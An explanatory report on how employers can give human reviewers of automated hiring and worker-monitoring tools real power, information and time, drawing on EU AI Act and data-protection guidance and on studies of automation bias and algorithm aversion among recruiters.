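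The business argument is sound, but it assumes that someone can tell whether a recruiter read an application or only clicked a button. That requires records of individual cases. In its draft guidance, the ICO tells employers to record how the human was involved in a decision. For the hiring funnel, such a record would show when the recruiter opened each application, what information she had, what she decided and when the outcome was sent. The employer could produce this record for 60 people, but for the other 940 it would have only a list of scores, 400 automatic emails and one click.

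According to Privacy Track, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement work for 2027. The authorities will look at candidates' right not to face solely automated decisions and their right to access their data. They have not yet settled their methods, and each can decide whether to take part and which organisations to approach.

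## Giving the reviewer power, information and time

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants decides that a person should consider the 940 whom nobody looked at. It can appoint a reviewer in an afternoon, but it takes more work to enable her to disagree with the tool and overrule it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out what such a person needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

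- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the tool or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case, the tool and her options to recognise a risk and avert it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

The first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employer that keeps power or information from its reviewer therefore can't fairly blame her for the result. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job.

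The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU institutions themselves use personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) restates the four conditions, except that it replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the reviewer can override the system when appropriate. Agency largely repeats causal power, and self-control is a useful condition to keep because a reviewer with full permission to override the system can still be too tired to do so by the 600th file.

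The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. These definitions are in one respect stricter than the British and Californian tests for human involvement. A recruiter who reads every file and has full authority could pass those tests even if her decisions were no better than the tool's. The EDPS does not offer its definitions as an interpretation of the law, but an employer that wants its review to improve decisions or prevent harm should prefer them.

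### The conditions in practice

A reviewer without the authority to change a decision can only observe it. She needs a way to advance a rejected applicant, the rejection email has to wait until she has finished, and the rest of the system has to accept her decision. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to have an effect, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A recruiter has a pseudo-option if she can move someone to the interview list but the hiring manager's dashboard still hides everyone who scored below the pass mark.

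Penalties for overriding a tool are harder to spot than the lack of an override function. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job-seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Its advisers could formally override the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

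Paperwork can act as a milder penalty. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written report, a busy reviewer has a good reason to agree. Sterz and colleagues add that reviewers may not override the tool if they expect to struggle to explain why. Asking for a one-line reason for either decision makes the paperwork equal. The employer should also consider who gets blamed for a bad hire. If colleagues blame a recruiter for a poor performer she advanced against the tool's advice, but blame nobody for one the tool recommended, she will learn to agree with the tool, whatever the written policy is.

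The reviewer doesn't need full control of the tool. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that she can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. But if she finds the same error 30 times, someone at the employer must be able to switch the tool off.

She also needs the application itself. The applicant with the two-year gap scored 0.29, and the covering letter might give a reason for the gap that the score doesn't show. If a tool flags a warehouse worker as slow, the evidence would include the scan times, the kind of goods, the scanner's fault record and the worker's own account. A reviewer who has only a dashboard of names, colours and percentages can check little more than whether 0.29 is less than 0.40.

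Some material that looks like evidence is just more model output. A language model's summary of a résumé may leave out the most important fact. An explanation such as "employment gap: −0.6" shows how the model weighed the gap, but not whether the gap is relevant to the job. The EDPS thinks explanations can help, but warns that they mostly describe how a system normally works and may not reveal that a case is beyond the system's abilities. A neat explanation can also make a bad model seem more credible.

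To weigh the score against the file, the reviewer has to know what label the tool predicts and where it fails, including which people it tends to misjudge. She should also know whose records it was trained on and who chose the pass mark. The EDPS recommends training reviewers with real examples of the system's failures and giving them guidance on what counts as a good decision when there is no objectively right answer. Hiring decisions seldom have one, and without such guidance the reviewer has little except the score to judge by.

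The reviewer also needs to know the work. Someone who has never picked orders in a warehouse may not realise that an aisle of heavy goods slows everybody down. A quick test is to ask the reviewer to describe a case the tool would get wrong. If she can't, she is unlikely to recognise one when it comes up for review.

Reviewers also need time. The EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to assess posts that software has flagged. A recruiter with full authority and every document may still approve the tool's rejections in batches if there are 500 files to review by Friday. Long, dull queues also wear down attention, which is why Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as a separate condition. In X-ray security screening, software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells operators whether they spotted them. An employer could add invented applications with obviously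 wrong scores to a recruiter's queue, as long as it kept them out of the real competition.

The reviewer should also have no personal stake in agreeing with the tool. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and issued debt notices over the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A recruitment team faces the same pressure if it has a bonus for filling vacancies quickly or a target for files per hour. So does a reviewer who is also the manager who chose the tool and promised the board that it would work.

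Even a well-meaning reviewer can have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both. Giving the duties to different people helps, though both people still work for the same employer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* also discusses rotating reviewers so that they don't become too aligned with the interests of the organisation or the provider.

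Rewarding disagreement would be no better. Sterz and colleagues mention people who override a system to feel needed, and a quota of overrides would encourage similar behaviour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of reviewers' screens, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from reviewing badly. It suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

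### Why the EU classes most of these tools as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Point 4 of Annex III lists the employment uses in this class. It includes tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also includes tools used on people already in work, for decisions about terms, promotion and termination, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance.

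Under the GDPR or California's three-part test, an employer can keep a decision outside the rules on automated decisions by involving a person properly. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a human reviewer doesn't exempt a tool from being classified as high-risk, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the tool to do. For example, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk even if they can review and override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that evaluates candidates is covered if it appreciably influences the decision.

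Article 6(3) of the Act has four exceptions for tools that would otherwise be on the list. The Commission reads them narrowly.

| Exception | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| narrow procedural task | drafting a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen | choosing the qualifications and rating résumés against them |
| improving finished human work | pointing out contradictions in a completed assessment | proposing a substantially different decision |
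| detecting patterns in past decisions | reporting inconsistencies for a person to examine | replacing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
| preparatory task | converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories | giving each applicant a suitability score |

None of the four exceptions applies if the tool profiles people, which means it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Fit scores and productivity rankings do this, so the exceptions exclude almost every tool that assesses individuals. They may not cover software that checks the reviewers either. In another of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions is high-risk because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

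The provider judges whether an exception applies, under the supervision of national authorities. It can't get an exception by splitting a screener into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combined system. The Act probably doesn't cover a form that asks a fixed yes/no question, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. The Act bans tools that infer workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions, and human review doesn't make them lawful.

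The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the consultation ran until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply with the duties.

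Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them for Annex III tools to 2 December 2027. The law firm COBALT says the amending law took effect on 27 July. Lawmakers' reasons for the postponement included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They also softened a general duty on staff training. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

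Some tools may remain outside the Act for longer, because it covers private employers' existing systems only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The Commission's draft gives that date as 2 August 2026, which was also the original start date, so employers should check it against the amended Act. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply in the meantime.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

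Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds the tool. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14(4) lists five things the tool must allow the reviewer to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

| Point | The reviewer must be able to | With a résumé screener, for example |
|---|---|---|
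| (a) | understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | she knows it handles foreign qualifications badly and notices when rejections double |
| (b) | stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | the screen or the training reminds her that a confident score can be wrong |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | she knows whether 60 is a probability, a rank or a mark out of 100 |
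| (d) | decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | she can advance someone who scored 0.29 |
| (e) | intervene in its operation or stop it safely | she can halt the rejection emails without losing the applications |

In the terms Sterz and colleagues use, points (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, and (d) and (e) concern causal power. Point (b) comes closest to self-control, but it is modest, since a person can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The list leaves out fitting intentions, so a provider could meet all five points and still sell the tool to an employer that pays its reviewers by the number of files they close.

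Article 14 also doesn't require a person to consider each applicant. It requires a tool that people can oversee, and an employer might satisfy it with a reviewer who monitors the tool and steps in when something looks wrong. Any duty to involve a person in each decision has to come from other law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. Both laws apply, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that complying with one doesn't automatically satisfy the other.

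The deployer's duties are in Article 26. The central one is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The employer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose
- monitor the tool, suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents
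- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the tool at work
- tell applicants and workers when it uses the tool to make or assist decisions about them

Public employers have some further duties, including assessing the tool's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this assessment mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools. Ropes & Gray also lists it, but most private employers don't have to do one.

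Article 26 covers authority and knowledge directly. Whether it also covers time, access to evidence and freedom from conflicting interests depends on how one reads "support". An employer could reasonably conclude that a trained reviewer with 30 seconds per file lacks the support she needs, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

### A time budget for 1,000 files

The employer therefore has to set the number itself. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read an application and one more to decide and write down a reason. At that rate, 1,000 applications take about 67 hours. Few people can read carefully for more than perhaps five hours a day, so one reviewer would need over 13 working days. At 30 seconds each, the same applications take about eight hours, or one long day. But in 30 seconds a reviewer can read only the score, the latest job title and perhaps the education section, so she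 won't find the sentence in the covering letter that explains an employment gap.

An employer that schedules one day to review 1,000 files has already decided how good the review will be, whatever its policy says about individual consideration. If it can instead spare 20 hours, that is enough for 300 files at four minutes each, and it has several ways to deal with the other 700.

| Approach | Files a person reads | Hours | What the employer gives up |
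|---|---|---|---|
| read everything | 1,000 | 67 | more than three times the available hours |
| accept only 300 applications | 300 | 20 | 700 possible applicants |
| remove 350 people with a fixed requirement, read the rest | 650 | 43 | any consideration of unusual cases among the 350 |
| read every rejection | 940 | 63 | any check on the people the tool advances |
| read a random sample | 100 | 7 | individual consideration for everyone else |

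Limiting the number of applications is the most honest approach because every application let into the competition is read properly, but the people left out lose their chance at the job. Closing the advertisement after 300 applications favours those who heard about the job first, who may be friends of current staff. The employer could instead draw 300 applications by lot. Rejected applicants might find that insulting, but a lottery doesn't repeatedly exclude the same kind of person.

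A simple eligibility rule works well if the requirement is essential, such as a driving licence for a driver. The rule can't account for someone who holds an equivalent foreign licence or will pass the test next week, unless the form lets them explain. Employers will also be tempted to add requirements until few enough applicants remain to review, and each new one removes people who could have done the job. Here, even a rule that eliminates 350 people leaves 43 hours of reading.

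Reviewing every rejection saves almost no time in hiring, because nearly all applicants are rejected. If there are only 60 interview places, any rejected applicant the reviewer reinstates must also replace one of the 60 the tool selected. To compare them fairly, she needs to read those 60 files as well, so she ends up reading all 1,000 applications.

The numbers are very different for existing workers. If a tool monitors 1,000 people and flags 30 for a possible warning, a reviewer with 20 hours can spend 40 minutes on each. Checking every adverse outcome is feasible here, and an employer would struggle to justify anything less. The reviewer should also look at some workers the tool didn't flag, or she may never learn that they did the same thing as those it flagged.

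### What a sample can do

Checking a random sample takes the least time because it only estimates how often rejections are wrong and does not find every mistake. Suppose that 94 of the 940 rejections are mistakes. A reviewer who reads 100 at random will find about ten of them. She can conclude that roughly one rejection in ten is wrong, give or take several percentage points, and that is reason enough to lower the pass mark or stop using the tool. But about 84 other wrongly rejected people are still in the unread pile, and she does not know who they are.

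Sampling therefore monitors the tool without putting a person into each decision, and the ICO takes the same view of spot checks. The EDPS adds that sampling happens after the decision, so the harm may already have happened when the reviewer finds the error, and that errors affecting a small group can go unnoticed. If a fault affects only 1% of rejected applicants, a random sample of 100 of them will miss it about one time in three.

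The EDPS recommends drawing a sample that represents different groups, and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For the résumé screener, that could mean reading extra files just below the pass mark and extra files with employment gaps. An employer can also avoid part of the delay by holding all 940 rejection emails until the reviewer has finished the sample. If she finds too many mistakes, the employer sends no rejections until it has fixed the problem. This gives some protection to applicants whose files she didn't read, although nobody has considered them individually.

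Sterz and colleagues mention another way to shorten the queue, which is to have a second tool pick the cases for human review. In their hiring example, it identifies applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair and leaves the doubtful ones to a person. They also describe a statistical method in which a model proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This makes sense for problems with known correct answers, but personnel records contain no correct answer for people the firm never hired, so the reliability of a hiring version would be hard to measure. No person reviews the cases that the second tool clears, so the employer has to oversee that tool as well.

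### Whether the reviewer sees the score first

A reviewer can see a file's score before or after she forms her own view. Most dashboards show the score first. Sterz and colleagues illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending. The prediction acts as an anchor and draws the judge's attention to facts that fit it. Similarly, a recruiter who has just seen a low score, such as 0.29, may read the résumé for reasons to reject it.

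Some researchers, including Sterz and colleagues, suggest withholding the tool's output until the reviewer has made up her mind. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to decide first when the task isn't urgent, because this makes automation bias easier to detect. With résumés, the reviewer would open the files with score, colour and rank hidden. The files would be in random order, since hiding the score would achieve little if they still came up in rank order. She would record "advance" or "reject" with a short reason, and only then see the score. If it disagreed with her decision, she would look again and make a final decision, and the system would keep both of her answers.

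This arrangement gives up most of what the employer bought the tool for. The reviewer sees the score only after judging a file, so she can't use it to decide which files to skip and has to read all 1,000. If she disagrees with the tool on 150 of them and spends four more minutes on each, the review takes 77 hours instead of 67. She may also dislike employment gaps as much as earlier recruiters did, which would bias her first judgement, and she may defend that judgement once she has committed to it. Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less readily when they have to think for themselves first.

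Showing the tool's output first can also help the reviewer by pointing her to something she would have overlooked, such as an expired certificate. An employer can keep some of that benefit by showing factual findings with links to the relevant lines of the résumé and holding back the overall score. The choice of findings will still steer her attention, but she can check each one against the résumé.

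Order also matters when a second person checks the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS distinguishes between a sequential check, in which the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, and a parallel check, in which each reviewer decides without knowing the other's answer. A parallel check reduces the risk that one reviewer's judgement will influence the other's, but both have to do all the reading. For 1,000 applications, the second reviewer's reading would take 133 hours, which few employers will pay for in a first sift. For the 30 flagged workers it adds 20 hours, which is much easier to justify when somebody's job may depend on the result.

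## How reviewers come to follow the tool, and what reduces it

A reviewer who has authority, the whole file and enough time can still approve whatever the tool proposes. She can also overrule the tool when it is right. Researchers have seen recruiters make both mistakes, in experiments and in firms' records.

### Whether people correct a biased tool

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and write to people who might suit a vacancy. In 2023 Jobindex began offering them a machine-learning tool's list of 100 recommended candidates before they started searching. Recruiters could open the list or skip it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) used the records of 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 to compare recruiters alone, the tool alone and the two together.

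They measure gender balance by dividing the share of available women selected for a vacancy by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. A ratio of 0.8 means that if recruiters contacted 100 in every 10,000 men, they contacted 80 in every 10,000 women.

| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
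| the tool alone | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| recruiters who opened the list and also searched | 37,070 | 0.85 |

The figure for the tool alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the tool's top candidates in the same numbers as the recruiters did.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the tool together are fairer than either alone. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to open the list, often based on how hard the job looked and what industry it was in. The vacancies where they opened it may have been easier to fill with a balanced group. The tool's recommendations hint at this, with a ratio of 0.710 for those vacancies and 0.699 for all vacancies. The gain is also small. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041.

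A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters opened the list, the tool's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters contacted from that list had a ratio of 0.79. The candidates they then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88. The mix of jobs can't explain the rise from 0.71 to 0.79, so the recruiters did correct part of the tool's imbalance, even though Jobindex hides names, photos and genders from them. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny helps, since the ratio was higher for the CVs recruiters acted on than for those they only saw, but they could not establish how looking at the list affected the later search.

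The study can't show whether anyone made better hires. Jobindex doesn't learn who got the job, and the ratio compares women and men across all available CVs, including those of people unqualified for the vacancy.

In other settings, people have taken on a tool's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington, studied the effect of biased language-model recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of how language models lean on workplace questions, summarises the results: people with a race-biased tool selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without a tool chose across racial groups at equal rates. The 90% is the top of a range, so the usual rate of agreement may have been lower, and an experiment can't establish how far a recruiter would follow the same tool at work. But the contrast with the unaided group means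 that people with no overall racial preference in their choices could acquire one from the software.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

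One group chose among applicants without a tool. A second had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, with the tool's grades beside them.

The tools only weakly influenced these professionals. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic tool shifted their choices towards men and against Italians. Professionals without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool showed no gender preference, and those with the generic tool favoured men.

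An employer therefore can't take reviewers' frequent disagreement with a tool as proof that its bias does no harm. If a tool changes only five choices in 100, but changes all five against women, women still lose five jobs. The experiment is a limited guide to real hiring, because only a few euros were at stake and the professionals saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV.

### Whether people improve an accurate tool

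Two older studies tested whether people make better selections than a tool. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used personnel records from 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, which was similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm marked them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred.

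The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

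Managers who made more exceptions to the test had worse hires. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they spotted something the test missed, those who made more of them should have had better hires. These managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter tenures in return for faster workers, because the firms that recorded output per hour showed no gain from exceptions.

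The main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers. A manager who offered the job to three green applicants, got three refusals and then hired a yellow one would look as though he had overruled the test. To reduce this problem, they controlled for local unemployment and the make-up of each pool of applicants. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with yellow and green applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired later. The applicants who had been passed over stayed 12% to 14% longer. This makes bias or error a likely explanation for many exceptions, but nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Length of stay is also a narrow measure of a good hire, though an understandable one for firms where the median worker left after 99 days.

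In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran a randomised experiment with 181 freelance recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so he knew the right answers. He gave each recruiter either no tool or one of three tools, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the last 32 counted.

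The table adds his estimated effects to the average of the group without a tool.

| Tool's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tool | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| about 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| about 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion is that recruiters with the 85% tool did worse than recruiters with the 75% tool because they stopped paying attention. The time recruiters spent on each application partly supports this. Those with the weaker tool spent ten seconds longer, but those with the better tool took about as long as people with no tool. How often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application barely differed.

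The evidence on accuracy is less clear. For the decision to interview or not, the difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. The weaker tool's advantage appears on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiter was, and it is only borderline statistically significant. Popular accounts have overstated the result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI were right slightly more often than those with none, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

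The title also draws attention away from the more awkward result that no group clearly beat its own tool. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have made, on average, about 11 fewer mistakes per 100 applications if they had copied every recommendation.

Both studies predate the current language-model screeners, and neither measured whether reviewers' choices favoured one group of applicants over another. The Danish and European studies did measure this, and they show that accuracy isn't enough to judge a reviewer by, because a reviewer can leave the number of mistakes unchanged and still change who is harmed by them.

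### Why a reviewer follows the tool

Reviewers can follow a tool for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The simplest reason reviewers follow the tool is that it saves effort. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) lists people's tendency to reduce the effort of making decisions as one source of human bias. Dell'Acqua turned the idea into a small mathematical model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application guarantees a correct decision but lowers her payoff by C. If she doesn't check, she relies on the tool, and her expected payoff is the probability p that its answer is right. She therefore checks only when 1 − C is greater than p.

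Suppose C is 0.1 and a tool gives every answer a confidence of 88%. The reviewer checks everything, because 0.90 is more than 0.88, and gets every case right. If the employer then buys a better tool that gives every answer a confidence of 92%, she checks nothing, and eight decisions in 100 are wrong. The decisions get worse even though the tool is better and nobody has been foolish or lazy.

Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that checking always reveals the truth, which he describes as a simplification. It is a large simplification for hiring, because recruiters without a tool in his experiment were right 72% of the time. A reviewer with that accuracy would do better to accept the answer of the tool that was right 92% of the time.

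A deferential reviewer, by contrast, may read the whole file and still follow the tool because she assumes it knows more than she does. This is reasonable if the tool is good, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did follow more accurate tools more often. But deference isn't automatic. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI.

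A tool can also look more impartial than it is. *BiasLab* found that language models consistently lean to one side on questions where the evidence is contested, such as whether employment gaps matter. A reviewer who is unsure about an applicant's two-year gap may ask a chatbot whether gaps matter and take its answer as a neutral second opinion.

A reviewer can anchor on the score even if she doesn't trust the tool at all. Warning her that the tool is unreliable ought to reduce deference, but it may not reduce anchoring, because she has still seen the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This result is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove that anchoring was the cause, because everyone who had a tool saw its grades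 from the start. A test of anchoring would need a group that saw the grades only after making their own assessments.

Fear of blame is hard to reproduce in an experiment where the worst penalty is a smaller bonus. The best evidence of it in the hiring studies comes from interviews that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 of their participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a tool. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common such attitudes are. Polish job advisers had a real reason to agree with their algorithm because their managers discouraged overrides, and recruiters whose managers are nervous about blame have a similar reason.

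A reviewer's own prejudice can make her follow a tool or reject it. Before choosing, the Joint Research Centre's participants said what sort of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool, so the tool's influence came on top of the reviewer's prejudice. A reviewer who prefers men will often agree with a tool that favours men, and an observer who sees only the agreement might mistake it for trust in the tool.

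This also limits what an employer can achieve by fixing only the tool. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2019 experiment in which Peng and colleagues balanced the tool's list of candidates by gender before people chose from it. This reduced gender bias in some occupations, but the bias persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

### Rejecting good advice

Psychologists call the opposite failure algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Gaudeul and colleagues think it describes their participants better than automation bias does. Most would have earned significantly more by always choosing the applicant with the higher grade. They overruled the grades so often that the groups with a tool earned no more than the group without one.

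Dell'Acqua told recruiters that his near-perfect tool's recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15% of cases. Nearly all of those overrides must have been mistakes. Recruiters with a lot of HR experience gained 11 percentage points from this tool, while the others gained 17. Experience seems to have made recruiters more willing to trust their own judgement, which helped a little with the 75% tool but hurt with this one.

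One explanation is that "People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms after Seeing Them Err", as the subtitle of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited by Dell'Acqua, puts it. Another is that reviewers believe they can see things a tool can't. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews thought they were better than the tool at judging an applicant's particular circumstances and softer qualities. They may often be right in their jobs, where they meet people, but in the experiment they had only the same six facts as the tool.

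When a tool gives a yes-or-no answer, overriding it reverses the answer, which corrects a mistake if the tool was wrong and creates one if it was right. A reviewer therefore improves on the tool's accuracy only if more than half of her overrides fall on its mistakes. This is difficult with a tool that is 85% accurate, because only 15 cases in 100 are mistakes and she has to find them among 85 correct ones.

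On Dell'Acqua's averages, recruiters overrode that tool in about 26 of every 100 cases and made 11 fewer correct decisions than it did. This implies that they corrected about eight of its 15 errors and made about 18 new ones. The same recruiters were therefore accepting too many of the tool's errors, roughly seven per 100 cases, and overriding too many of its correct decisions.

Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad, but in hiring they often aren't. The employer loses perhaps an hour if a reviewer wrongly sends a rejected applicant to interview, but if she wrongly confirms a rejection, the applicant loses the chance of the job and nobody finds out. An employer may therefore reasonably want reviewers to overturn the tool's doubtful rejections more readily than its recommendations, even if total errors rise.

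### The evidence on remedies

Advice on reducing automation bias usually includes explanations, training, warnings, displays of uncertainty, written reasons, and having reviewers judge the file before they see the score. The studies of recruiters and HR staff test some of these measures much more than others.

Some evidence supports telling reviewers how accurate the tool is. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the 75% tool much less than the 85% tool and looked at the applications for longer. They were working recruiters, though they did the task online with constructed applicants. The effect may not come from the stated accuracy alone, because the 75% tool also made more mistakes, some of which the recruiters saw during practice. An overall accuracy figure can help a reviewer judge how often to doubt the tool, but not which applicants' scores to doubt. Marking individual scores as uncertain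 might help with that, but Dell'Acqua didn't test it. He only told the recruiters with the two imperfect tools that mistakes occurred in close calls.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both groups with a tool saw a grade beside each fact, showing how that fact had affected the overall grade. Since both groups had these explanations, the experiment doesn't show whether they helped, but they didn't stop the generic tool from shifting choices against women. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports another experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. That experiment was about algorithmic advice in general, so it is only indirect evidence about recruiters. People don't always fail in this way,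 since the same article says that child-welfare experts have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

Practice with feedback should help, since a reviewer can learn where a tool fails only if she finds out when it was wrong. Every recruiter in Dell'Acqua's experiment received feedback on the first 12 applications, so he couldn't measure its effect, but those with the 85% tool still performed worse than the tool itself. At Jobindex, the gender balance of the candidates contacted improved over 27 months in the vacancies where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learnt the tool's strengths and weaknesses, which is plausible because nobody retrained the tool in that time, though other things may have changed. Recruiters in most firms get far less feedback than those in the experiment, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained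 about the lack of feedback.

A warning about bias also looks weak on present evidence. The Joint Research Centre's researchers told HR and banking professionals that the generic tool took account of gender and nationality, which is a blunter warning than a vendor is likely to put on a dashboard. The professionals' choices still moved in the direction of the tool's bias. No group used the generic tool without the warning, so the warning may have reduced the shift. A line in a training slide about unconscious bias is unlikely to do more.

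An alternative to warning people about prejudice is to remove the information that triggers it. In 2021, Jobindex stopped showing names and photos and stopped asking for gender. Recruiters who searched without the tool still contacted women at 0.81 times the rate for men. The change may have helped, but Kaya and Bogers had no data from before it to compare with. They suspect that the tool learnt some of its imbalance from the period when recruiters could see names and photos. If so, hiding that information from reviewers now doesn't remove its effect on a model trained on data from before the change.

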